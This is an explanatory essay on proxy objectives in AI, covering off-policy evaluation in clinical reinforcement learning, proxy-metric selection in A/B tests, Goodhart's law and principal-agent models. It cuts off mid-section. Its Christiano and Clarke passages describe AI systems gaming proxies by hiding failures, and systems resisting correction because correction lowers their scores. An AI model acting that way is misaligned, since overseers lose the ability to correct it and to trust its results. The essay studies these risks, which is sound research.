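# Does choosing AI objectives because they can be evaluated favour measurable but wrong goals?

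## What it means to choose an objective because it can be evaluated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns to make sequences of decisions by maximising a numerical reward. People have to specify that reward, and they can only specify something they can compute, whether from a game score, a blood test or an answer key. This may pull them towards what is measurable and away from what they wanted, a worry that is older than AI. Economists call it Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the same pattern in school test scores, citation counts and the rewards of machine learning. A narrower worry is about how designers choose between objectives. They often have several candidates, and they may prefer one because they can check how well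 a system does on it. The question is whether that preference systematically leads them to the wrong one.

A hospital that wants software to recommend treatment for sepsis, in which an infection sets off organ failure, must choose what the software should maximise. Every few hours, someone has to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The hospital will not experiment on patients with an untested program, so it has only the records of patients whom its doctors treated as they saw fit. Survival seems the obvious goal, and the records show it once per patient, at the end of a long run of decisions, while they show blood pressure every hour. In milder illnesses, deaths are also rare. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) mention both survival and stable vital signs as possible rewards in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning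 in healthcare*, but warn that rewarding only blood pressure targets may produce a system that does long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

Researchers who build such systems tend to mix the two. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when patients already on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, should start a second, vasopressin. Its reward combined death in hospital with hourly blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. Death was not rare in the outside datasets, where between 28% and 43% of patients died. The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in those datasets, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the program's advice had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81), but this result lost statistical significance when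 the researchers gave every component of the reward equal weight.

The original weights included −20 for a death and +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, objected that small hourly rewards can add up until they outweigh the penalty for death. Without discounting, twenty hours with a falling dose would offset the penalty for one death, and the records cover up to 120 hours per patient. Nobody has shown that this explains the recommendations. Murray and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis with weights under which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

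The *intended goal* is what the designers or the people affected want the system to achieve. For the hospital, that is for patients to live and recover well. The *objective* is the quantity designers use to train, select or judge a system. An objective is a *proxy* if they use it in place of the intended goal because it is easier to measure or check. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. *Evaluability* is how confidently someone can estimate the value of a policy under an objective, given the data or checks available. *Fidelity* is how closely changes in the objective track changes in the intended goal, in direction and size.

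Fidelity is a matter of degree, and even survival is an imperfect measure of what a patient wants from a hospital. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no information on how well survivors could think or move afterwards, so their mortality figure leaves that out. A measure can also be faithful over one range and not over another. Raising a dangerously low blood pressure probably helps a patient, but using more drug to raise a normal one probably does not, and nothing in the objective of maximising blood pressure would make a program stop once the pressure was normal.

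### Judging an untried policy from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from records made under a different one. The most common methods reweight the records, so that patients count for more if their doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and for little or nothing if they did something else.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar patients, and doctors gave 20 of them, or 2%, a high early dose. The new policy would give that dose to everyone. The estimate of its death rate therefore depends on only those 20 records, each of which must represent 50 patients (1 ÷ 0.02). If 5 of the 20 died, the estimated death rate under the new policy is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. One more death among the 20 would raise the estimate by five percentage points, as much as 50 more deaths would in a trial that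 gave all 1,000 patients the dose.

The problem is much worse for sequences of decisions. For each decision in a patient's stay, the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action is divided by the probability that the doctors chose it, and the patient's weight is the product of these ratios. If the new policy would certainly choose two actions in a row that doctors each chose 2% of the time, independently, the weight is 2,500, and a group of 1,000 patients would on average contain fewer than one match. If doctors never took the action, the division is by zero and no reweighting can help. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) states that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." Reweighting therefore requires *overlap*, which means that doctors must have taken every action under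 evaluation often enough in similar cases.

They also measured how few patients such an evaluation can depend on. Their sepsis program chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, with a reward for survival at the end. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average carried any weight in the evaluation, and their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with an average of 13. Even for a policy of always giving the treatment doctors gave most often, only 167 patients carried any weight.

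Statisticians summarise the loss as the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. More data does not necessarily prevent the loss. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated drug policies on 44,894 stroke patients and found an effective sample size of 0.21% of that number, or about 94 patients.

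Rhee therefore turned to a method that fits a model of future reward instead of reweighting, and found an apparent improvement of 0.0101 over doctors on the study's reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward came largely from patients' disability three months later, which depends heavily on how ill they were on arrival. Once Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predictable from their condition at admission, the improvement shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. So a tight estimate makes an objective evaluable only if the confidence it gives is warranted.

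Changing the objective can ease the overlap problem in two ways. If rewards come every few hours, a patient's record has to match the new policy only up to the hour of each reward, whereas a reward for survival requires a match over the whole stay. The objective also determines which policy is best, and if that policy resembles what doctors already do, many records will match it. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) turns this into an explicit test that a reward must pass.

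### Coverage, speed and automatic checks

An objective can be evaluable for different reasons, and evidence about one reason may not apply to another. One reason is coverage, which means that the data contain enough cases in which people did what the policy would do. Coverage depends on how close the policy is to past practice, and frequent measurement does not guarantee it. For example, hourly blood pressure readings don't help evaluate a dose that no doctor has ever given.

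Another is speed. A system treating a diabetic patient can be rewarded or penalised for the patient's blood sugar at every step, but for the patient's death only once, and late. Speed matters even when coverage is not a problem. For example, a company may be free to try a new design on its users but unable to wait years to see whether they are better off.

A program can check some objectives, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. The system can produce millions of new attempts and have each one marked, so old records hardly matter. Medicine has nothing like this. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with robotics and games, where researchers can validate a reward by letting the system act and watching the result. Even with an automatic check, passing may not amount to doing the job, because a test suite covers only the cases that somebody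 thought to write.

The main bodies of evidence on this question involve measures that appeal for different reasons. In medicine, *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for how patients feel, function or survive, appeal mostly because they give results sooner. The *verifiable rewards* used to train language models appeal because answers can be checked automatically.

### Substitution, direction and harm

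The suspicion about evaluable objectives contains three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the next. The weakest is that choosing an objective because it can be evaluated replaces the intended goal with a proxy. This is clearly true if the hospital drops survival and keeps blood pressure, but only partly true of a mixed reward like the one in the vasopressin study. It is false when the intended goal is itself easy to check, as when someone only wants a list in alphabetical order.

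A stronger claim is that the substitution errs systematically, so that someone could say in advance where the system will go wrong. A proxy could also be a poor guide without favouring any direction, and its errors would then tend to cancel over many choices. For vital signs, overtreatment is a plausible prediction, since drugs change the measurements. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on conventional hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than policies trained on the paper's own reward, which penalises treatment. But the need for coverage favours what doctors already do, and Gottesman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that learning from records would be most reliable for refining existing practice. The direction of the error, if there is one, seems to depend on what made the objective possible to evaluate.

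The most important claim is that choosing an objective because it can be evaluated gives a worse result than using the intended goal would have. That result may still be better than the starting point. Neth gives a toy case with two goods, happiness and beauty, under a limited budget, where the true value is their sum and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 2 units of each, maximising the proxy raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25, although about 6.6 was attainable. Starting from 3 units of each, maximising the proxy lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25. In both cases, maximising the true value would have given a better result.

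Neth's example allows the intended goal to be maximised directly, but a real hospital can only train on noisy records of it. Xu and colleagues argue that this noise is reason enough to reward physiology instead, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment, so a program trained on survival alone learns false links between treatment and outcome. Their evidence is mixed. For sepsis, training on an organ-failure score gave a much better result than training on survival (−13.1 against −45.3, higher being better), while for dialysis survival came out slightly ahead, with wide and overlapping intervals. Both comparisons were scored using a reward that a language model had written, and a comparison of death rates would have been more persuasive. They also found that conventional step-by-step rewards based on physiology correlated poorly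 with mortality, which weakens the case for preferring such rewards and is part of the reason they designed a new one.

*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, bears more directly on the comparison. The researchers kept survival as the main reward and varied the weight on physiological measurements, the proxy, from 0 to 0.5. A weight of 0.2 gave the largest estimated reduction in mortality, larger than with no proxy. Higher weights increasingly shifted the optimisation away from survival. These estimates also come from old records rather than a trial.

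### The case for selecting on evaluability

People who insist on evaluable objectives are mostly trying to prevent harm. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the standard reason: a bad policy can have severe consequences, so designers need to predict how a policy will perform without deploying it. If they cannot evaluate an objective, they cannot use it to detect a harmful policy in advance, however well the objective matches what they want.

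The 2018 sepsis experiments show how this happens. Their reward was survival, about as faithful an objective as hospital records offer, yet the programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records held many bad outcomes with treatment and almost none without it. One standard estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy compared, because the patients doctors had left untreated were the mild cases. A hospital that followed this ranking would have withdrawn care. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general hazard, because estimates for rarely used treatments are extrapolations and a program that searches for the highest estimate will tend to select them.

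One response is to demand proof of improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a rule under which a hospital would adopt a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement over current practice is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the procedure approved a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. If the objective is hard to evaluate, the bound will rarely be above zero and the doctors will carry on as before, which is safe but improves nothing. That gives designers a good reason to look for an objective on which proof is possible. But that objective may still be the wrong one, since proof that a policy improves blood pressure doesn't show that it improves anything else. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar point about tests of AI models before release, describing them as valuable but unstable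 once developers start to optimise for them.

Designers can also make a system easier to evaluate by keeping the objective and restricting the policies instead of changing it. Gottesman and colleagues recommended this in 2018, advising researchers to stay close to what physicians do. Pei and colleagues took this approach in a system where a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes treatments, and a separate model picks among them by their estimated effect on long-term outcome. On held-out patients, the system's estimated value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to clinicians does not guarantee that the records cover every treatment the system selects. It also makes the system unlikely to find a good treatment that clinicians rarely use.

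## Formal models: when a precise proxy beats a noisy goal, and when it does not

Designers sometimes accept a less faithful objective because they can evaluate it, and in a simple enough setting they can calculate whether the trade is worthwhile. One such setting is an A/B test, where a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who did not see it. The intended goal is usually a *north star metric*, the outcome the company ultimately wants to improve, such as how many subscribers stay. Because that outcome is often slow or noisy to measure, companies decide many tests by something quicker, such as how much people watch. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) worked out how much deciding this way improves the north star metric. Netflix, where they work, has used their framework to choose its own decision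 rule.

Random assignment solves the problems of coverage and confounding, so random error is the main remaining reason one metric is harder to evaluate than another.

### What a company gains by deciding on a proxy

Suppose the company tests many changes, each with a true effect on the goal and a true effect on a metric S. Across changes, both effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, so half of all changes harm the goal. The company sees only an estimate of the effect on S, which includes random error because each test has a limited number of users, and it adopts a change whenever the estimate is positive.

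Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects on the goal. Let ρ be the correlation between the true effects on S and on the goal, which measures fidelity. Let r be the correlation between the estimated and true effects on S, which measures evaluability. The metric's reliability is r², the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between changes rather than from error.

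The estimate is positive for half of the changes, and among those it averages about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, a property of the bell curve. For each standard deviation by which the estimate exceeds zero, the true effect on the goal is higher on average by σ times the correlation between the two. That correlation is ρ × r, because the error in the estimate has nothing to do with the true effects and can only dilute the link. An adopted change therefore brings 0.8 × σ × ρ × r on average. Since the company adopts half of what it tests, the gain per test is:

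expected gain = 0.4 × σ × ρ × r

Chou and colleagues give this as a proportionality, and their derivation gives the constant, 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A company that knew every true effect on the goal would gain 0.4 × σ per test, so ρ × r is the share of that gain it would get by relying on a metric instead. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, had already reached the same product in a different way, by defining a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome.

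The following numbers are invented. The last column gives the total gain from 100 tests, in units of σ.

| Metric used to decide | Fidelity (ρ) | Evaluability (r) | ρ × r | Gain over 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Proxy A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Proxy B | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| Proxy C | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.18 | −7.2 |

An r of 0.2 means that only 4% of the variation in the estimates is real, so a company that decides by the goal itself is choosing almost at random. Proxy A tracks the goal only moderately well but still doubles the gain. Proxy B is the most precise but does worse than the noisy goal. Proxy C tends to move against the goal, so measuring it more precisely increases the harm. The company loses 7.2 over 100 tests by using it, but would lose only 1.6 if its r were 0.2.

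The ranking also depends on the size of the tests. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that large experiments favour faithful metrics and small ones favour precise metrics. A company therefore has no single best proxy. Here, the goal would match proxy A if each test had a little over seven times as many users. The goal's r would then be 0.48, while proxy A's product can never exceed 0.5, however large the tests. When a hospital evaluates a policy from old records, the effective sample size matters in the same way as the number of users. A hospital that seems to have plenty of data, as with Rhee's stroke records, may therefore be in the same position as a company with tiny tests.

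Many companies adopt a change only if the improvement is statistically significant, and this rule can make a nearly irrelevant proxy a better metric than the goal itself. The rule multiplies the gain by a constant that differs between metrics and is much smaller for noisy ones, though Chou and colleagues treat it as a minor complication. If the estimate must exceed zero by 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, the gain over 100 tests from using the goal as the metric falls from 8 to about 1.3, because almost no changes pass. Proxy A's gain falls from 16 to 8. Proxy B, which is almost unrelated to the goal, still brings a gain of 3.1, which is now more than the goal brings.

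### Why precise metrics may be unfaithful

A designer who ranked the four candidates by r alone would discard the goal first and choose proxy B. That would be a bad choice, but it wouldn't show a systematic bias. Choosing by r favours unfaithful proxies only if r and ρ are negatively related among the candidates. If r and ρ were unrelated among the available proxies, the most precise proxy would on average be as faithful as any other.

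One reason to expect this is that the outcomes people care about tend to be broad, late or rare. A broad outcome, such as a pupil's success in life, has many causes besides the one under test, and a late one leaves time for more of them to intervene. When an outcome is rare, even a useful treatment changes its rate by little compared with the standard error. Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients in each group and the treatment cuts the frequency of some event by a tenth. If the event happens to 2% of patients, the rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, about one standard error. If it happens to half of them, the rate falls by five points, about seven standard errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe long-term outcomes as both slow to react and noisy, and call alignment with them and sensitivity "often competing" aims.

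Another reason is that a metric can have a high r either because its error is small or because it moves a lot, and it may move for reasons unrelated to the goal. Suppose a metric's true effects reflect the goal exactly, and both these effects and the error have a variance of 1. Then ρ is 1, r is 0.71 and their product is 0.71. Now suppose the metric also responds to things unrelated to the goal, which adds 3 to the variance of its true effects. Its r rises to 0.89, but ρ falls to 0.5 and the product to 0.45. The metric is now easier to evaluate but less useful as a proxy. Clicks on headlines are probably like this, since a lurid headline can increase clicks a lot but does little to keep subscribers.

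Companies can also overestimate how closely a metric tracks their goal. Heavy users are more likely to stay subscribed, whether or not a change that increases use also makes people stay. When chance puts a few more heavy users in one group, it raises the estimates for both use and retention, and a company reviewing past tests may mistake this for a link between true effects. Chou and colleagues simulated tests with a million users per group and a true correlation of 0.8. At their default settings, the shared noise adds as much to the apparent gain as the true link does, making the gain look twice as large as it would from the true link alone. A metric with no true link to the goal would look equally good if its noise were twice as strongly correlated with the goal's noise.

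Running more tests of the same size does not remove this bias. It favours sensitive metrics, such as page visits, over ones that are harder to move, such as purchases, even when purchases track revenue better. The remedy is to split the users in each test into two groups, using one to make the decision and the other to score it. These simulations concern which proxy to choose, not whether to use one. At the default settings the goal is as reliable as the proxy (r is about 0.58 for both), so a company would do better to use the goal.

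A measure can be both precise and faithful to the goal. A company can measure the goal itself with less error by adjusting for what it knew about users before the test, which raises r and leaves ρ at 1. Some precise proxies also measure the only step through which an intervention can affect the goal. If a water filter can save lives only by preventing diarrhoea, counting cases of diarrhoea is nearly as faithful as counting deaths, and it is more precise because cases are far more common.

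A measurement can also be easy to collect but imprecise. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of nutrition research, where people's reports of what they eat are easy to gather but inaccurate. A designer who picks such a measure for convenience may do worse on both ρ and r. Manheim believes that people too often measure what is easy, partly because of cost, but he does not count how often. The formula cannot determine this frequency either, because the relation between r and ρ depends on which candidates people actually consider.

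### Goodhart's law

So far ρ has been fixed, and as long as it stays fixed, optimising harder does not turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. Suppose the company generates many candidate changes and keeps the one that scores best on proxy A. The expected gain is 0.62 × σ if it chooses among ten candidates and 1.30 × σ if it chooses among a thousand. With proxy C, choosing among a thousand gives an expected loss of 0.58 × σ, but proxy C was harmful from the start. A useful proxy can become harmful only if its relationship with the goal changes, and the optimisation itself may cause that change.

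Goodhart's law is about this change. According to Manheim, the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed it first, in how people exploit the metrics used to judge them. The economist Charles Goodhart independently noticed that inferences about a system break down when the rules change. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased the law in the familiar wording about measures and targets.

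*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck and other causes of a high score. For example, height correlates with basketball skill, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players. The formula already includes this variant, which shrinks the gain without reversing it.

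The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, records of patients in shock, who have low blood pressure, would overstate the benefit of raising normal blood pressure.

In the *causal* variant, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions. The pupils then ask questions that hinder learning. Chou and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake because their ρ compares the effects of changes, not the habits of users. But they can estimate ρ only from the kinds of change that a company has already tried.

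The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. If a university selects applicants by school grades, they have a reason to take easier classes.

OpenAI observed a proxy turning in this way in work on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Its researchers trained a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and used its scores as a proxy for careful human judgement, which is slow and expensive. The simplest way to optimise such a proxy is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from just four answers was enough for people to like the results noticeably better.

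With reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarising text, performance on the true objective typically began to fall after about 10 nats of optimisation. Nats measure how far optimisation has moved a model's answers from where they started, and choosing the best of about 60,000 answers would move them equally far. So the proxy was useful over a long range before it became harmful. The point at which performance starts to fall depends on the reward model, and the researchers hoped that better reward models would delay it. They could detect the fall only because they had some access to the true objective.

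In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published a theorem about maximising a proxy that leaves out some of the things that matter. If everything draws on the same limited resources, maximising the proxy completely drives everything left out to its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to it could raise the proxy further. Neth points out that this alone does not prove harm, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss.

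Neth therefore adds the condition that something the proxy omits must start above its minimum and matter so much that every attainable outcome with it at the minimum is worse than the starting point. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no quantity of trivial papers could make up for losing all the significant ones, the department must end up worse off than it began. The result holds only for complete maximisation and does not establish when the decline begins, so the department might improve for years first.

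A natural remedy is to optimise the proxy and stop when results on the intended goal start to get worse. Neth observes that this requires someone to know at least whether those results are improving or worsening. That is a weak kind of evaluability, but a designer who cannot evaluate the intended goal at all cannot know when to stop.

### Rewarding the measured task

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of how rewards change what people do. An employer (the *principal*) hires a worker (the *agent*) who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

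Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week, and spends half of them preparing pupils for a test and half teaching them to write and think. The two kinds of teaching are equally tiring. The school can measure test results but not how well pupils write and think, and it now offers a bonus for test results. Only test preparation earns extra pay, so a teacher who cares only about pay and fatigue moves all 40 hours to it, even if the bonus is small. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school would have done better to pay the salary alone.

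Paying teachers a fixed wage can work better than paying them for test scores, even if the test measures what it covers with perfect accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. Accuracy strengthens the incentive to neglect what the test leaves out, because a teacher can count on an accurate test to reward every hour of preparation.

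The model also explains why past data can mislead. Among teachers on fixed salaries, energetic ones may do well at both tasks, so test results and the rest of a pupil's education rise together and ρ is positive. Once the bonus is introduced, every extra hour on one task is taken from the other, and ρ can turn negative, which no amount of data from salaried teachers would reveal. This result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If preparing for the test also made it easier for pupils to learn to write, a bonus could help both.

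A computer program does not get tired, but the things it allocates, such as doses, staff time or screen space, are often limited in the same way. The program's case is also harder, because a school can drop the bonus and rely on the teacher's own wish to teach well, while designers who train a program only on the measured task may have nothing similar to rely on. The closest equivalent to a fixed salary may be to optimise the proxy less hard.

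### Will AI widen the gap?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make this problem much larger. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Nobody can use trial and error in that way to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Trial and error therefore serves goals that people can measure over short periods. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will speed up progress towards those goals more than towards others.

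Christiano expected proxies to work for a while and then diverge from what people wanted. For example, a police force that sets out to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. At first, people would notice such problems and correct the proxies. As systems became too complex for anyone to follow, people would have to find corrections by trial and error, judging them by some other measurable result. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. This is a forecast that isn't based on measurements, but its mechanism is the same as in the models above, in which a powerful search applied only where r is high reduces ρ.

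In the comments on the essay, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make matters worse, since people and organisations already pursue what is easy to measure. He regarded the difficulty with unmeasurable goals as a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system might not share. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this limitation. But he replied that machine learning largely consists of methods that try many things and do more of what works, and that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong.

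Other commenters thought that AI would also provide the solution. Rohin Shah expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, so that they could keep up with the systems they had to judge. Carl Shulman thought the slow decline would not last. He expected people to quickly use fairly trustworthy AI to undo things like the pursuit of clicks, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would go on to lose nearly all control. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might combine easily measured goals with a complex understanding of the world, in which case proxies could capture more of those values than Christiano feared.

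John Maxwell proposed trying many measurements and keeping those that generalise best. Companies do something similar when they use their past experiments to choose proxies, as Chou, Tripuraneni and their colleagues recommend. This is a good way to avoid a badly chosen proxy, but it does less to address Christiano's worry about strategies unlike anything in the past experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that the fear did not fit the large economic literature on principals and agents. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but greater intelligence is not one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the employer's losses are still modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubted that more capable ministers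 would leave the child worse off. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had to show why.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which belongs to the same literature, the teacher is perfectly rational and a badly chosen bonus does real damage, but the school understands what the teacher will do and can choose not to offer the bonus. Losses stay modest in models of this kind partly because the employer foresees the agent's options and can rely on the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong challenged the assumption that the contract is reliable, replying that Hanson assumes there are institutions that can stop agents from abusing their power. Without such institutions, a child monarch with very capable ministers might not stay on the throne for long. The assumption that the employer foresees the agent's options seems just as doubtful,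 since a search over millions of strategies is useful because it finds ones that nobody had foreseen.

People have sometimes spotted a bad objective immediately. In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig used his own optimisation method to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig was planning his own meals, so he could judge the results independently of the objective. Christiano worries about cases where every available check is itself a target of optimisation.

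Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggested five reasons why people who noticed the problem might still fail to change course. Organisations that gave up the measurable objective would lose ground to those that kept it, and people who profited from it would lobby against change. The evidence of harm would be vague, while the evidence of success would be numerical. Society might come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them, and the systems themselves might resist correction because it would lower their scores.

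Clarke reaches different conclusions about precedents from existing institutions. Police departments in the United States used a system called CompStat to track crime and judge officers. In New York, recorded crime was down by 80% in one year, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. Even 40% is a large improvement, but Clarke thinks the system may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, because it pressured officers to under-record crime and pursue the wrong people. The pressure to publish also distorts academics' work, but Clarke considers it plausibly beneficial on balance, since much important research continues and no better system is obvious.

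Shah questioned another of Clarke's examples, in which predictive algorithms biased against people of colour direct policing. Shah was not sure that people would, on reflection, choose the alternative if it meant more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers. Clarke agreed that an algorithm with an easily measured goal could sometimes be better than people pursuing the wrong goals. But Clarke added that each such choice may entrench the algorithm and set a precedent for using others, at a time when more capable systems could do greater harm, and that this drawback is hard to quantify.

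## Experiments that select rewards by what past data can evaluate

Formulas alone cannot show how often the easily evaluated objective is the wrong one. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers selected rewards partly by how well they could evaluate them from old records. Earlier work fixed a reward and looked for policies that were provably good enough under it. In 2020, Prasad and colleagues instead asked which rewards make such a proof possible.

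*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) took the earlier approach. The user of its algorithm chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%. The algorithm searches a fifth of the records for a promising policy and tests that one policy on the rest. It returns the policy if a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance is above the minimum, and otherwise returns nothing. Computing such a bound from old records is called *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*.

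Prasad and colleagues tested the reward as well, for two reasons. First, hospitals cannot easily collect new data, so a reward is of little use if they cannot evaluate the resulting policy with existing records. Second, doctors mostly treat patients sensibly, so if a reward leads to treatment very unlike theirs, the designer probably left out something important.

### How the selection works

Their main application was the ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient. Doctors must decide when to take the patient off it, which they call weaning. Waiting too long risks infection and heavy sedation, while going too early may mean reintubation, in which doctors have to put the breathing tube back. The program decides every hour whether the patient should be on or off the machine. Its reward is a weighted sum of three penalties:

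reward = w₁ × (penalty for more than 48 hours on the ventilator) + w₂ × (penalty for reintubation) + w₃ × (penalty for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator)

The sizes of the weights add up to 1, so choosing a reward means deciding how much each penalty matters relative to the others. A policy's value is the same weighted sum, applied to the total of each penalty that patients would incur under it, with later hours counting for less. Once researchers have estimated these three totals, they can calculate the policy's value under any weights.

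They estimate the totals by *per-decision importance sampling*, a form of the reweighting used in most off-policy evaluation. It multiplies each hour's penalty by the ratios for the decisions up to that hour only, which makes the estimate less erratic than one that reweights whole stays. But multiplying the ratios can still produce very large weights, even when the treatments are common. If the new policy always chooses actions that doctors chose half the time, a record that matches it for 20 decisions has a weight of about a million. Researchers call this growth the curse of horizon, and avoiding it is one of the aims of *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

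The next step is to put a lower limit on the policy's value. Prasad and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein bound, which does not assume that the estimates follow a bell curve. For a 5% risk of error, it works out as:

lower bound = average − 2.7 × s/√N − 8.6 × b/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of records, s is the standard deviation of the estimates from individual records, and b is the largest value that any policy could achieve. A reward counts as *evaluable* if the lower bound for its best policy is at least (1 − Δe) times the estimate. The designer chooses the threshold Δe.

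Suppose there are 1,000 records, the estimated value is 10 and s is 20. If we leave out the last term, as the researchers do in their test, the lower bound is about 8.3. The reward passes if Δe is 0.4, which requires a lower bound of at least 6, but fails if Δe is 0.1, which requires at least 9. If s were 60, the lower bound would be about 4.8 and the reward would fail at both values of Δe. A large s usually means that the policy differs from what doctors did, so the test favours rewards whose best policy resembles past practice.

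It can also reject rewards that the data could evaluate. Thomas and colleagues tested a similar bound on simulated data with occasional very large values, like those importance weights tend to produce. They allowed the bound to be wrong 5% of the time, but it was never wrong in 100,000 trials. Such a cautious bound is safe, but it makes an objective look harder to evaluate than it is.

A separate test checks whether a reward is *consistent* with past behaviour. The value of the new policy must be within a factor Δc of the value of what doctors did, both measured by the reward under test. If doctors score 10 and Δc is 1.8, the new policy must score between 5.6 and 18. Prasad and colleagues included the upper limit because they wanted to restrict how far a program could depart from practice, and an apparent doubling of performance may well be an error. But it would also exclude a treatment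 policy that really was twice as good.

A designer could also make the same reward pass or fail the thresholds by changing a constant added to it. The consistency test compares ratios, so the researchers add this constant where necessary to keep every value positive. Values of 1 and 3 differ by a factor of 3, but after adding 100 to both they differ by only 2%.

Neither test makes the other redundant. If doctors treat similar patients in very different ways, the records cover many kinds of treatment, and it may be possible to evaluate a policy far from the average doctor's. A hospital with varied practice can therefore evaluate more objectives than one where everyone follows the same protocol.

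A reward is *admissible* if it passes both tests. There is no way to list all such rewards, because each set of weights requires training a policy and estimating its results. The designer proposes some weights, and an algorithm checks them. If they fail, it searches for the closest weights that pass, repeating the search several times and averaging the answers. So the designer's view of the goal still counts, but evaluability constrains it.

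A designer who tries hundreds of rewards will also probably find some that look evaluable only by chance. Thomas and colleagues point out that if an algorithm tests two policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one error can reach 10%. The reward finally chosen therefore needs a test on records not used in the search.

### Results on simulated tasks

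Prasad and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the true reward. In the simplest task, a program had to reach the top right corner of a two-dimensional map. The true reward gave equal weight to moving right and moving up. They trained an expert on this reward, made the expert sometimes step left by mistake, and recorded 1,000 journeys.

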